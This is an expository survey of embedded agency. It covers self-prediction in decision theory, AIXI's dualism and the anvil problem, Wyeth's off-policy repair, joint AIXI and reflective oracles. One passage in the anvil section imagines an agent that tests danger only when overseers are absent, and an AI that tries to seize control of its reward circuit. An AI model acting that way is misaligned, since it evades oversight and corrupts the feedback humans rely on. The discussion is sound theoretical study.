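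Hájek's objection to Levi matters most for agents with limited computation. Even an agent that is certain it will choose rationally may not know which option is rational, since it is deliberating to find that out. Until it finds out, the worse options are still serious possibilities for it. Only an agent that saw every consequence at once would already know, and it would not need to deliberate.

#### Whether the probabilities have a use

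Rabinowicz suggests that an agent can save effort by assigning probabilities to its own options, because it need not spend long on an unattractive option that it is unlikely to take. These probabilities also help to explain why some decisions are unstable. In a standard example, Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for you there. The more you lean toward Aleppo, the more likely Death is to be there, which makes Damascus look better, and the reverse happens if you lean toward Damascus.

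If the prediction is perfect and you give yourself a probability p of going to Aleppo, Death is there with probability p. Your chance of surviving is then p in Damascus and 1 − p in Aleppo, so the two look equally good when p is one half. Hájek describes Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which the agent repeatedly raises its probability of choosing options that look better than its current mix of options. Formal agents such as Self-AIXI and MUPI also predict their own actions as they choose.

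Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, denies that causal decision theory forces agents to predict their own acts. Hájek thinks it sometimes does, and the examples suggest that each is right about some cases. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays more whatever the opaque box contains, so the agent can choose without assigning a probability to its contents. In the Damascus case, the theory's verdict depends on where Death probably is, which depends on where the agent will probably go.

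Joyce also argues that agents need beliefs about their own acts while they deliberate. He treats an intention as a kind of belief that helps make itself true. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), he adds that an agent's beliefs about its immediate acts are so close to the causes of those acts that the agent can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation.

Joyce and Levi may disagree less than they seem to. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, point out that Joyce lets a deliberating agent ignore its evidence about what it is likely to do. He also rejects reasoning of the form "I am likely to do this, so I should". Much of the dispute is then about whether to call a half-formed intention a belief. An agent can store a probability for its own act without treating it as a reason to act. In the Death in Damascus case, the probability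 matters only as evidence about where Death is.

### The choice as an intervention

Causal graphs give an exact form to the idea that a choice comes from outside. A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. To represent an intervention, as Judea Pearl and others do, one deletes every arrow into the chosen variable and sets its value by hand. Here is the graph for the parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats:

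```
before:   parasite → symptoms     parasite → petting → enjoyment
after:    parasite → symptoms                petting → enjoyment
```

Suppose 10% of people have the parasite, and 90% of them pet a kitten when they meet one, compared with 30% of everyone else. Then 36% of people pet the kitten, and a quarter of those have the parasite. Someone who watches a stranger pet a kitten should raise their estimate of the probability that the stranger is infected from 10% to 25%. In the edited graph, petting has no causes and so is not evidence of anything that came before it, and the probability stays at 10%. Causal decision theory drops P(a | s), which has the same effect as deleting the arrow. The chooser now appears uncaused in the model, although the parasite still affects what people do.

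Huw Price treats this as a feature of the agent's point of view. According to Hájek, Price thinks there is no evidence, from the chooser's own perspective, about how they will choose, and rejects Pearl's view that such evidence exists but that people should ignore it while choosing. The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who called his present action "the only ultimate contingency". Liu and Price attribute a similar intuition to Jenann Ismael, who describes choices as epistemic "wild cards" that validate themselves. Evidence can't settle a choice in advance for the person making it, because whatever they decide will be true.

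Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, illustrate the point with a breakfast order. If the owner of a guesthouse asks whether you will have toast tomorrow, you can predict the answer from your habits. If she asks whether you will have toast now, you normally answer by deciding. If she then asks whether you *expect* to order it now, she is in effect repeating her question. Liu and Price accept that a phone in your pocket could predict your order in the meantime, but they deny that the prediction would be yours, because the phone does not share responsibility for your decision.

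Hájek replies that choosers usually have more evidence than onlookers, because they know their past choices and can notice a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. It would be odd if they alone were unable to use that evidence.

A further objection is that deleting the arrows into an embedded agent's choice hides any effects that the causes of that choice have on other things the agent cares about. Suppose two copies of a deterministic program face the same decision with the same inputs. They will choose alike. But if one copy represents its choice as an intervention, it holds the other's choice fixed while varying its own, and so it considers impossible outcomes in which the two choices differ.

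A defender can answer that the edited graph is a tool for working out what an act would bring about, not a description of the world, and that the agent can keep the original graph for making predictions. This is a fair answer in the parasite case, where petting a kitten doesn't cause infection. It is less satisfying for the two copies, where the dispute is about which outcomes the agent should compare. Price and Ismael may be right that choosers have to see their choices as open, but that doesn't settle what should stay fixed when they imagine choosing differently.

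### Which events are the agent's actions

To delete the arrows into its action, an agent has to know which event in its model is the action. An embedded agent controls some of the events in its world, but it has no output channel that identifies which one is its action.

Spohn notes that an act is under an agent's complete control only relative to a model. In a model that ignores possible obstacles, walking across town can be a single act. A more detailed model includes each step, and the agent may then be unsure of arriving, so it can no longer just choose the whole walk. Levi similarly holds that the same proposition can describe an act in one decision and a state of the world in another. For example, an agent making a decision today can only predict what it will have for dinner next week, but it can choose the dinner when the time comes.

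An agent could try to identify its own actions by checking which events match its decision whichever way it decides. The movement of a working arm passes this test, while the weather doesn't. But the other copy's choice also passes, because it always matches the agent's own. An agent that relied on this test alone would count the other copy's choice among its own actions. To exclude it, the agent would need to know which events its decisions cause, and it can't learn this just by watching which events match them.

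## AIXI, an agent that models the world from outside it

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical standard for general intelligence. AIXI has unlimited computing power and starts out knowing almost nothing. It considers every environment a program could produce and acts to get as much reward as it can. An embedded agent may have trouble working out which events in its world are its own actions, but AIXI never does, because its definition gives it a separate channel for them. Nobody can build AIXI, but its exact definition lets researchers check what a dualistic agent would get wrong.

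### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI combines Solomonoff induction with planning. Suppose it will act for m steps in all and has reached step t. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a definition that comes down to two lines, one for prediction and one for planning:

```
prediction:  ξ(e_1...e_m || a_1...a_m)  =  sum of 2^(−length(p))
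             over all programs p with U(p, a_1...a_m) = e_1...e_m

planning:    a_t = argmax  sum   max    sum   ...  max  sum  (r_t + ... + r_m) × ξ(e_1...e_m || a_1...a_m)
                    a_t    e_t  a_t+1  e_t+1       a_m  e_m
```

The symbols have these meanings:

- a_k is the action at step k, e_k is the percept that follows it, and r_k is the reward contained in that percept.
- U is a universal computer. It runs a program p on the list of actions, and it must print each percept before it reads any later action.
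- length(p) is the program's length in bits.
- ξ, the Greek letter xi, is the total weight of the programs that would print these percepts in response to these actions. The double bar marks the actions as given, not predicted.
- argmax picks the action that makes everything to its right as large as possible. After that, AIXI averages over percepts, which it doesn't control, and maximizes over later actions, which it will choose once it has seen those percepts.

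Suppose AIXI has one step left, and only two programs fit everything it has seen. In a 10-bit program, the red button gives a reward of 1 and the blue button gives nothing. In a 12-bit program, the rewards are reversed. The shorter program gets four times the weight, so the expected reward is 0.8 for red and 0.2 for blue, and AIXI presses red. With two steps left, pressing either button would reveal which program is right, so AIXI would be certain to get a reward of 1 on the last step. The expected total would then be 1.8 for red and 1.2 for blue.

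The full definition sums over infinitely many programs. Some print a few percepts and then nothing more, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. The missing probability belongs to the programs that will never print another percept.

### Why AIXI is not in its own model

AIXI's model treats actions as free inputs. The programs respond to actions, but none predicts what AIXI will do, and the formula contains no probability for an action. For either button, the probabilities of the next percepts add up to at most 1, and over both buttons they can add up to almost 2. If ξ also divided its probability between the buttons, the total could not exceed 1. AIXI can therefore learn from what happens after it presses a button, but not from having pressed it. This matches a causal graph with the arrows into the choice deleted.

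AIXI is also harder to compute than any environment it considers. The environments are all lower semicomputable. AIXI's choices are limit-computable if they only need to be within a small margin of the best, and finding the very best action may be harder still. No program in the mixture computes what AIXI does, so Rob Bensinger of MIRI concludes in *Solomonoff Cartesianism* that no evidence could convince AIXI that it exists.

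A different choice of computable programs would not avoid this. A predictor that eventually succeeds on every computable sequence can't be computable itself. If it were, another program could run it and always print the symbol to which the predictor assigned the lowest probability, producing a computable sequence on which the predictor fails.

Hutter also defined AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs of at most l bits and allows each at most t steps per decision. Each decision takes AIXItl about t × 2^l steps, which is more than 10^300 if l is 1,000. AIXItl's own program is longer than l bits, so it isn't among the programs AIXItl considers either.

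### The anvil problem

*Solomonoff Cartesianism* describes a thought experiment in which AIXI runs on an impossibly powerful computer inside a robot and is rewarded for scientific discoveries. AIXI does so well that its makers let it design its own experiments, and it drops an anvil on its head to see what happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls this the anvil problem.

AIXI's model can include the anvil, the robot and even a computer inside the robot, but not the connection between that computer and AIXI's future choices. The planning formula assumes that AIXI will pick the best available action at every step up to m, whatever happens to any object in the world. AIXI's expectations about what it would perceive after the impact depend on its experience. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, suggests that it might expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If dirt on the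 camera lens had obscured its view, it might even expect to see better without the camera.

One proposed fix is to let the programs halt. The standard mixture already includes programs that stop printing, so Bensinger overstates the problem when he writes that endings are missing from the standard set of hypotheses. But his main argument still holds, because a program that stops when the anvil lands has to contain an instruction to stop. If that instruction adds 20 bits, the program starts with about a millionth of the weight of an otherwise identical program that keeps going. Both predict everything up to the impact equally well, so the agent's observations never change their relative weights.

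AIXI can predict some endings. After the numbers 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4, it might well expect 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger answers that a robot's experience as it approaches a cliff is nothing like this countdown.

Its makers could also train it by lowering its reward whenever it approached a cliff. It would then learn what they consider dangerous, which may differ from what is dangerous. If it noticed that punishments came only when someone's hand was near the reward button, it would have a reason to test the cliff when nobody was there.

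Defenders of AIXI reply that dualism has little to do with this, because anything that learns by trial and error can make a fatal mistake before it learns better. One parent who read Bensinger's dialogue commented that only precautions and constant watching had kept their children from making such a mistake. Defenders add that death could appear to AIXI as a black screen and the lowest possible reward forever, which a short program can generate.

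Bensinger answers that the reason for a mistake matters. A toddler who has never seen anything crushed lacks data, and more data will help. AIXI also has a biased prior. It could watch any number of other robots stop working under anvils without concluding that an anvil would stop it from working too, because it doesn't count itself as one of them.

This seems right about the prior, but AIXI might still learn caution. Another reader of the dialogue imagined an AIXI that runs on several linked machines in different places. Whenever one is destroyed, AIXI can no longer see or act there. It could learn this pattern like any other and expect the same if the last machine were destroyed. A single robot that had lost an arm and then one of its cameras might generalize similarly. The anvil story is therefore better evidence about how AIXI would have to learn of the danger than about what it would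 do.

Bensinger expects two further problems. AIXI would see little point in upgrading its own hardware, because its model cannot represent how a hardware change would affect its reasoning. It would also try to seize control of the circuit that registers its rewards. The second problem comes from caring only about percepts, and an agent with an excellent model of itself could have it too.

### Bridge hypotheses and naturalized induction

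Bensinger (2020), in *Naturalized Induction*, names the problem that AIXI leaves open. A reasoner using naturalized induction would learn from data while treating itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world it is reasoning about.

A hypothesis about the physical world doesn't settle what the agent will perceive. The hypothesis might describe every electric charge in a robot's memory, but the robot needs another rule to get from those charges to what it sees. Bensinger calls this rule a bridge hypothesis. AIXI can't revise its only bridge hypothesis, which is that it perceives whatever the environment program prints. A naturalized reasoner would weigh many bridge hypotheses, each paired with a hypothesis about the physical world, and would prefer pairs in which both parts are simple.

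A robot whose camera writes to a memory chip might learn that a magnet near the chip changes what it sees, and adopt the bridge hypothesis that it perceives whatever the chip contains. By watching other machines, it could also learn that a falling anvil destroys a chip. Together these imply that an anvil falling on its own chip would end its percepts. This prediction follows from laws the robot already uses to explain everything else, whereas AIXI's programs need an extra instruction, and therefore more bits, to make percepts end.

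An agent can also go wrong by treating its own states as ordinary objects in the world. TALE-SPIN, a storytelling program from 1976, had rules for characters who carry or pull other characters, and it treated falling as gravity moving a character. When Henry Ant fell into a river, the program inferred that gravity was in the river too. It then concluded that gravity drowned, because gravity could not swim and had no friends to rescue it. A reasoner without bridge hypotheses might similarly conclude that sweetness is a substance in the world because something tastes sweet.

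The proposal was informal, and Bensinger conceded that it might have worse, unnoticed flaws. In the discussion of *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, one reader argued that agents might not need special bridges. An agent could treat its decision as a mathematical fact about what a certain program outputs on a certain input, and ask what would follow in every world that contains the program. Yudkowsky replied that the agent would still need to recognize its own program within a world and know how to interpret a newly added sensor. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism is a later attempt to formalize naturalized induction.

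### An agent that always runs hot

Some of AIXI's difficulties would remain even if it had better beliefs, because it has no control over how it computes. Nate Soares of MIRI devised the Heating Up game to show what this can cost. A robot called Rob plays against an opponent called Omega:

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | Rob 2, Omega 2 | Rob 1, Omega 1 |
| Rob exploits | Rob 3, Omega 0 | Rob 1, Omega 1 |

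Rob can find out how to exploit Omega only through a long calculation, which warms Rob's processor. Omega measures Rob's temperature and defects if and only if Rob heats up. If Rob knows this, it should avoid long calculations and cooperate, for a payoff of 2.

AIXItl runs through an enormous number of programs before every move, so the robot running it is always hot. Omega therefore always defects, and AIXItl gets 1. This can happen even if all of AIXItl's predictions are correct. It would learn that Omega defects whatever it does, which is true of any robot running AIXItl. It can't find out that a cooler robot would earn more, because computing less isn't one of its actions.

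People can't stop their brains from giving off heat either, so the game may require something that no thinking agent can fully do. The outcome also depends on Omega's rigid rule. AIXItl's temperature is the same whatever it decides, so the temperature gives Omega no information about the decision. If Omega used Rob's record instead, it would do better to cooperate with a hot robot that exploits it less than half the time. Still, the game is a concrete case in which an environment gets information about an agent other than through the agent's actions, which AIXI's model excludes.

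In another of Soares's games, Omega gives a robot $100 for $1, but only if the robot's program visibly commits it to the trade. AIXItl can't qualify, because it can't rewrite its own program. Connecting its output to its program memory would let it do so, but it might then replace itself at the first step with a different program, and the theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply.

### Recomputing the actions AIXI would have chosen

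Hutter has always denied that AIXI would drop the anvil. He argues that people once believed they had souls separate from their bodies and mostly got along fine. Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, was not convinced, because people can also learn that their thinking is physical, for instance by seeing that electrodes in the brain change what someone does. He asked whether AIXI could make the same discovery. The two eventually realized that they had been assuming different things about what AIXI does on off-policy histories.

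AIXI's definition determines its choices only for histories that it could have produced itself. If electrodes make a robot controlled by AIXI go right when AIXI would have chosen left, the history contains an action that AIXI would not have taken, and someone has to specify what AIXI does next.

The natural rule is to take the recorded history as given and choose the best next action. AIXI then behaves like someone who takes over the controller after watching a friend play a video game badly. Just as the friend's bad moves are no evidence about the rules of the game, AIXI's own strange past actions give it no evidence about the world, so it can't learn from the electrodes that its brain is physical.

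Wyeth's repair is to ignore the recorded actions. At every step, AIXI uses its percepts to recompute what it would have chosen from the beginning:

```
a*_1 = AIXI(empty history)
a*_2 = AIXI(a*_1 e_1)
a*_3 = AIXI(a*_1 e_1 a*_2 e_2)
...
```

Its next action is the next one in this list. At step t, this takes about t times as long as before, but the result is still limit-computable. The two rules draw different lessons from the electrodes:

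| | Action AIXI reasons from | Percept | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural rule | right | the robot moves right | "right" moves the robot right |
| Wyeth's repair | left | the robot moves right | with the current on, "left" moves the robot right |

With the repair, AIXI attributes any corruption of its actions to the environment. If the corruption is computable, AIXI already gives some weight to a world that reverses the agent's choices whenever the current is on, because that world is an ordinary environment.

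Wyeth proved that the two situations are equivalent. Let μ be the real environment and f the rule by which its physics corrupts actions. Let μ_f be an environment that first applies f to whatever action it receives and then responds as μ would. Every sequence of percepts has the same probability in these two cases:

```
repaired AIXI in μ, with its actions corrupted by f
ordinary AIXI in μ_f, with its actions intact
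```

Rewards are part of the percepts, so the expected total reward is the same too. The proof relies on the fact that the repaired AIXI's choices depend only on its percepts. For a single step, the probability of a percept e is the same sum in both cases, taken over every action a′ that the robot might carry out:

```
f(a′ | a*) × μ(e | a′)
```

Suppose going right gives a reward of 1, AIXI chooses to go right, and the corruption reverses one action in ten. Both agents then get the reward with probability 0.9.

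The theorem guarantees only that the repaired AIXI does as well as ordinary AIXI would in μ_f. It doesn't guarantee that AIXI learns about the corruption before an anvil crushes its brain. Wyeth argues less formally that AIXI could learn this if engineers first interfered with its brain in small, harmless ways. The effects would obey the same physics as everything else, so programs that derive them from physics would be relatively short and would gain weight. Those programs would also predict that crushing the brain would corrupt every later action and perhaps end all reward. AIXI would then try to avoid the anvil, although it still couldn't represent its choices as the output of its brain.

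#### Why the repaired agent believes in its own free will

Wyeth argues that the repaired AIXI would usually favor other hypotheses over the one that its choices have no effect. That hypothesis seems plausible because the brain's physics produces the robot's movements whether or not anyone interferes with the brain.

Two programs could predict what the robot's arm will do. The first reads AIXI's choice from its input and predicts that the arm will carry it out, which is always right as long as nobody interferes. The second ignores the choice and predicts the movement from the physical state of the brain. To match the first program's accuracy, it would have to calculate what AIXI will choose, and no program in the mixture can do this exactly. If the second program gives the actual movement a probability of 90% at each step, its weight relative to the first falls by a factor of nearly 38,000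 after 100 steps.

When the current is on, the choice no longer predicts the movement, and the physical program predicts it better. AIXI can therefore favour a program that relies on the choice when the brain is undisturbed and on physics when it isn't, in which case it believes in its free will exactly when its choices take effect.

Price and Ismael hold that choosers have to see their choices as open. In this agent, that view follows from ordinary prediction, because its model takes the choice as an input, whereas a physical explanation would have to compute it.

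#### What the repair leaves unsolved

No physical machine could compute AIXI's ideal actions, so a real version would have to approximate them, and its approximations would improve with more computing power. After an upgrade, it might recompute its past actions, find that the results differed from what it had done, and count its earlier mistakes as corruption. It could then conclude that acquiring more computing power reduces corruption. Wyeth suspects that this could happen with some approximation methods but has not been able to prove it.

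The repaired agent learns about its place in the world only through interference with its actions. It may not infer that it is a computer just from seeing that computers exist. It also seems unable to reason from its own existence, as people do when they ask what kind of world is likely to contain observers like them. Wyeth isn't sure that either limitation matters in practice.

The repair still depends on an accurate memory of percepts, because the agent recomputes its actions from them. A drug that altered this memory would cause a different kind of damage. The repair also doesn't help in the Heating Up game, because the agent still can't choose to compute less.

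### Predicting actions and percepts together

Wyeth doubts that people remember the decisions they make. They may remember only what they saw and heard themselves do, and reconstruct their decisions from that. This suggests a more radical change, in which the agent predicts its own actions by the same rules as everything else it observes. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI. Other researchers had generally assumed it would fail, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail before.

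AIXI's programs take in actions and print percepts. Joint AIXI instead uses Solomonoff's prior over whole histories, so its programs have to produce the actions as well. To predict the next percept, it conditions on the history and on the action it is considering, and then it plans in the same way as AIXI. The two agents differ in how they weigh a program:

```
AIXI:         prior weight × probability it gave the past percepts
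joint AIXI:   prior weight × probability it gave the past percepts and all the actions, including a_t
```

Suppose two programs have the same prior weight and have predicted the percepts equally well, but the first gave the latest action a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.1. AIXI would weigh them equally, while joint AIXI would give the first nine times the weight of the second. Joint AIXI treats the action as evidence about the environment, so it follows a form of evidential decision theory. It is short-sighted in one respect, because its prediction for a given step takes into account the actions up to that step but not later actions it intends to take.

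The actions stop being evidence if one assumes that they come from a policy independent of the environment. The mixture then equals AIXI's, up to a constant factor. Self-AIXI, another agent that predicts its own actions, makes this assumption.

#### An environment that copies the action

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward is the number it chose.

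AIXI learns to predict these rewards. If the shortest copying program is 20 bits long, AIXI assigns the whole sequence of rewards a probability of at least about one in a million, however long the sequence and whatever the actions. This limits its total error, so the probability it assigns to the correct next reward must approach 1.

Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. For some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct reward does not converge to 1, and its probability for the whole sequence of rewards converges to 0. Wyeth and Hutter derive this from a theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about Solomonoff's prior. The theorem covers sequences of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before it. For some of these sequences, the prior never fully learns the pattern, though a person would spot it quickly.

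This can happen because "the reward copies the action" is not a complete hypothesis for joint AIXI, whose programs must also predict the actions. In the troublesome sequences, no program can generate the actions. A program that copies each action perfectly into the reward can then lose weight to one that predicted the actions better but doesn't go on to copy them.

AIXI's guarantees therefore don't carry over to joint AIXI. The probability that joint AIXI assigns to the true percepts can fall below AIXI's by an arbitrarily large factor. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's probability can also fall arbitrarily far below joint AIXI's, because treating actions as evidence should sometimes help with prediction.

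#### What normalization changes

Solomonoff's prior has the same missing probability as AIXI's mixture. Normalization removes it by dividing the probabilities of the possible next symbols by their sum, so that they add up to 1. With this change, joint AIXI's probability for the correct percept converges to 1 in every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions are.

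The copying environment is one of these, so the two theorems together show that joint AIXI without normalization learns not to expect the wrong reward there, but repeatedly assigns an appreciable probability to there being no next percept. This is almost the reverse of the anvil problem, where AIXI expects its percepts to continue after the impact.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, though the question is open. They also describe a different mixture that may be more promising. It first turns each joint hypothesis into an environment, then scores that environment only on how well it predicted percepts. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives the true percepts at least as much probability as either AIXI or joint AIXI.

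#### Who chooses the actions

In both theorems, an adversary may choose the actions to make prediction as hard as possible. A working joint AIXI would choose its own actions, and it might never produce a sequence that makes prediction hard. Nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case because joint AIXI, like AIXI, is harder to compute than its hypotheses. It predicts its own actions, but none of the programs it considers generates them. Its prior therefore lacks a grain of truth about its own behaviour, and little can be proved about what it will do. Reflective AIXI, which uses a special oracle, is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so it does not need to treat its own actions as an adversary's.

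## Reflective oracles: predictors that can predict themselves

No program that AIXI considers can compute what AIXI will do. Most predictors that average over a class of programs have the same problem, because averaging over the whole class is harder than running any one member. Solomonoff induction, for example, requires identifying the programs that will never print another bit, and no program can identify all of them.

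A halting oracle, which can tell whether any given program will stop, would solve this problem for ordinary programs. But a predictor that uses a halting oracle is not an ordinary program, and the oracle can't answer questions about machines that consult it. The predictor would need a stronger oracle to include such machines among its hypotheses, and using that oracle would again leave the predictor itself out of them. Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that this happens with every deterministic oracle.

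*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) considers a weaker device that only has to report whether a machine outputs 0 or 1, and may give either answer if the machine runs forever. This device also fails, because a machine can use it to predict its own output and then output the opposite.

### The query and the answer rule

A reflective oracle gets around this by answering some questions at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, introduced the idea for machines that can flip coins and consult the oracle. In the version for prediction, a query has three parts: a machine M, a history x of the bits so far, and a threshold p between 0 and 1. It asks whether M, given x, outputs 1 with a probability above p. For a machine that always stops with an output, the rule is:

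```
P(M outputs 1 given x) > p     the oracle answers 1
P(M outputs 1 given x) < p     the oracle answers 0
P(M outputs 1 given x) = p     the oracle may answer 0 or 1, with any odds
```

Every call uses fresh randomness, so the same question can get different answers when the probability is exactly p. A machine can find M's probability to any accuracy by asking about one threshold after another. If the answer is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0 at 0.75, the probability lies between them, and the machine tries 0.625 next.

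If a machine may run forever, the oracle divides the probability that it never stops between the outputs 0 and 1. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must use a single number between 0.5 and 0.7 as the probability of a 1 when answering every question about M. The probabilities for every machine's next bit then add up to 1.

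### The liar machine

The standard test is a machine that asks whether it will probably output 1 and then does the opposite. It can refer to itself because, by Kleene's theorem, a program can obtain its own code. Fallenstein and colleagues write it as follows, where O is the oracle:

```
M = 1 − O(M, 0.5)
```

Let z be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. The machine outputs 1 whenever the answer is 0, so it outputs 1 with probability 1 − z. There are three cases:

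- If z is below 0.5, the machine outputs 1 more than half the time. The rule then requires the oracle always to answer 1, so z would have to be 1.
- If z is above 0.5, the machine outputs 1 less than half the time, and z would have to be 0.
- If z is exactly 0.5, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time. Its probability equals the threshold, so the oracle may answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent, so every reflective oracle answers this query with a fair coin flip. If the threshold were 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7, and the machine would output 1 with probability 0.3.

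The contrary agent at the fork in the road could defeat even a probabilistic forecast, because it read the exact probability and acted on it deterministically. A machine with a reflective oracle can't do this, because it can approximate its own probability to any precision but can't determine whether that probability is exactly 0.5. If it tries to act on a comparison with 0.5, the oracle's random answer makes the machine's behaviour random too, so a forecast of 50% is correct.

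### Why such an oracle exists

An oracle has to get every query right at once, including queries about machines that ask about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this is possible with a fixed-point argument:

1. Take any proposed list of probabilities, one for each answer the oracle might give and one for each machine's output. The list need not be consistent.
2. Update the oracle's answers. Where a machine's listed probability is above the threshold, the new answer is 1, and where it is below, the new answer is 0. Where they are equal, any probability of answering 1 is allowed.
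3. Update the machines by one step of computation. If a machine's next step is a coin flip, for example, its new probability is the average of the listed probabilities for the two machines it could become. If the next step is an oracle call, the listed answer probabilities supply the weights.
4. A list that is among its own permitted updates describes a reflective oracle.

Ky Fan's extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinitely many dimensions guarantees that such a list exists. The theorem requires the permitted updates to form a set without gaps, so the oracle must be able to randomize. Without randomization, the answer to the liar machine's query would jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold and skip the only consistent value.

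This proof doesn't provide a way to find an oracle, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) does. Its program puts all queries in a list. At stage k, it gives the first k queries answer probabilities that are multiples of 1/2^k, and runs each machine for at most k steps to look for violations of the rule. If it finds one that it can't repair, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. Each stage has finitely many options, so every answer eventually settles, which makes the resulting oracle limit-computable.

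Leike and colleagues prove that no machine can use reflective oracles to solve the halting problem, because the random answers hide too much information. This weakness is useful, since a halting oracle would let the liar machine compute the answer instead of querying the reflective oracle for it.

### A predictor in its own hypothesis class

Reflective Solomonoff induction uses machines with access to a reflective oracle as its hypotheses. Each one takes the bits so far and outputs the next bit. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor describe the predictor as a procedure for producing a bit with the right probability:

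1. Pick a machine at random, giving shorter machines more weight.
2. Use the oracle to turn it into a machine that never gets stuck.
3. Run the new machine from the beginning. If its output doesn't match the history, go back to step 1.
4. If it does match, output its next bit.

Step 2 begins with a coin flip. On heads, the procedure outputs the oracle's answer for a threshold of 0.5. On tails, it uses that answer to move the threshold to 0.25 or 0.75, then repeats. If the oracle assigns M a 0.6 probability of outputting 1, the procedure outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and is certain to stop eventually, even if M might never stop.

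The procedure needs only coin flips and oracle calls, so it is one of the machines in the class. Its hypotheses therefore include the possibility that its data come from a copy of itself. It can also handle an environment that always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. That environment would defeat any computable predictor, but this predictor's probability for a 1 converges to 0.5. This is correct because the environment calls the same oracle, so its output becomes random too.

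The same method works for an agent that has to choose. Suppose the agent can take action 0 or action 1, with utilities between 0 and 1. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano build a machine E that tries out both actions in a model of the world, and let the agent act on a single oracle call about E:

```
P(E outputs 1)  =  (utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2
action          =  O(E, 0.5)
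```

In one of their examples, action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15. If these payoffs have utilities of 1 and 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. If the two actions were equally good, the oracle could answer at random without making the agent worse off.

The world may contain other agents of the same kind, which choose actions by querying the oracle about machines that model this agent. Two ordinary programs that simulated each other would run forever, but these agents always finish because each makes an oracle call instead of simulating the other.

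Reflective AIXI extends the method to long sequences of actions and percepts. Its hypotheses can contain other reflective AIXIs, so it does not need more computing power than everything in its environment. But it still has input and output channels, and its hypotheses take its actions as given, so its choices enter its model from outside. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues also follow causal decision theory, so two identical copies in a prisoner's dilemma would predict each other correctly and still defect.

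### Players that learn to predict each other

Game theory usually begins with a list of players, as if they were different in kind from the rest of the environment. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted to model players as ordinary parts of it. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players were deterministic programs that could predict each other, neither could settle on a side, because whichever was going to lose would switch.

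With a shared reflective oracle, both agents play heads half the time. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that produces it. The randomness that game theory attributes to the players comes from the oracle's answers.

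These agents already know the game and one another's programs, but the problem is harder for agents that have to learn. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an endlessly repeated game will approach a Nash equilibrium if each acts optimally on its beliefs and those beliefs contain a grain of truth about the others' strategies. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

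Leike and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 1, and the other gets 0. In one class of strategies, each strategy cooperates until some chosen step, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best response is also in the class. But if the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, best responses may fall outside it. Larger classes usually have the same problem, because an optimal learner tends to be more complex than anything it is learning about.

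#### The 2016 solution and Thompson sampling

Leike and colleagues show that the class of everything computable with a reflective oracle includes the mixture over all environments in the class and an optimal policy for each of them. A Bayesian agent can therefore give positive weight to environments that contain other Bayesian agents as powerful as itself. The optimal policies are also limit-computable if the oracle is, whereas Leike and Hutter had shown that AIXI is not.

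A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play when the agents also have to learn the game. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents that play matching pennies without knowing what game it is. Each has a dogmatic prior that makes the agent nearly certain departing from a fixed pattern of play will lead to the worst possible reward forever. One agent repeats a fixed sequence and the other always shows the same side. Either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern, but its prior keeps it from trying.

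Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. This makes it explore enough to learn. If all agents in a computable game do this, the probability that a given agent is playing within any chosen margin of its best response converges to 1. The agents may still respond badly in off-policy histories, since they never learn what would happen there.

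#### Bayesian players in known games

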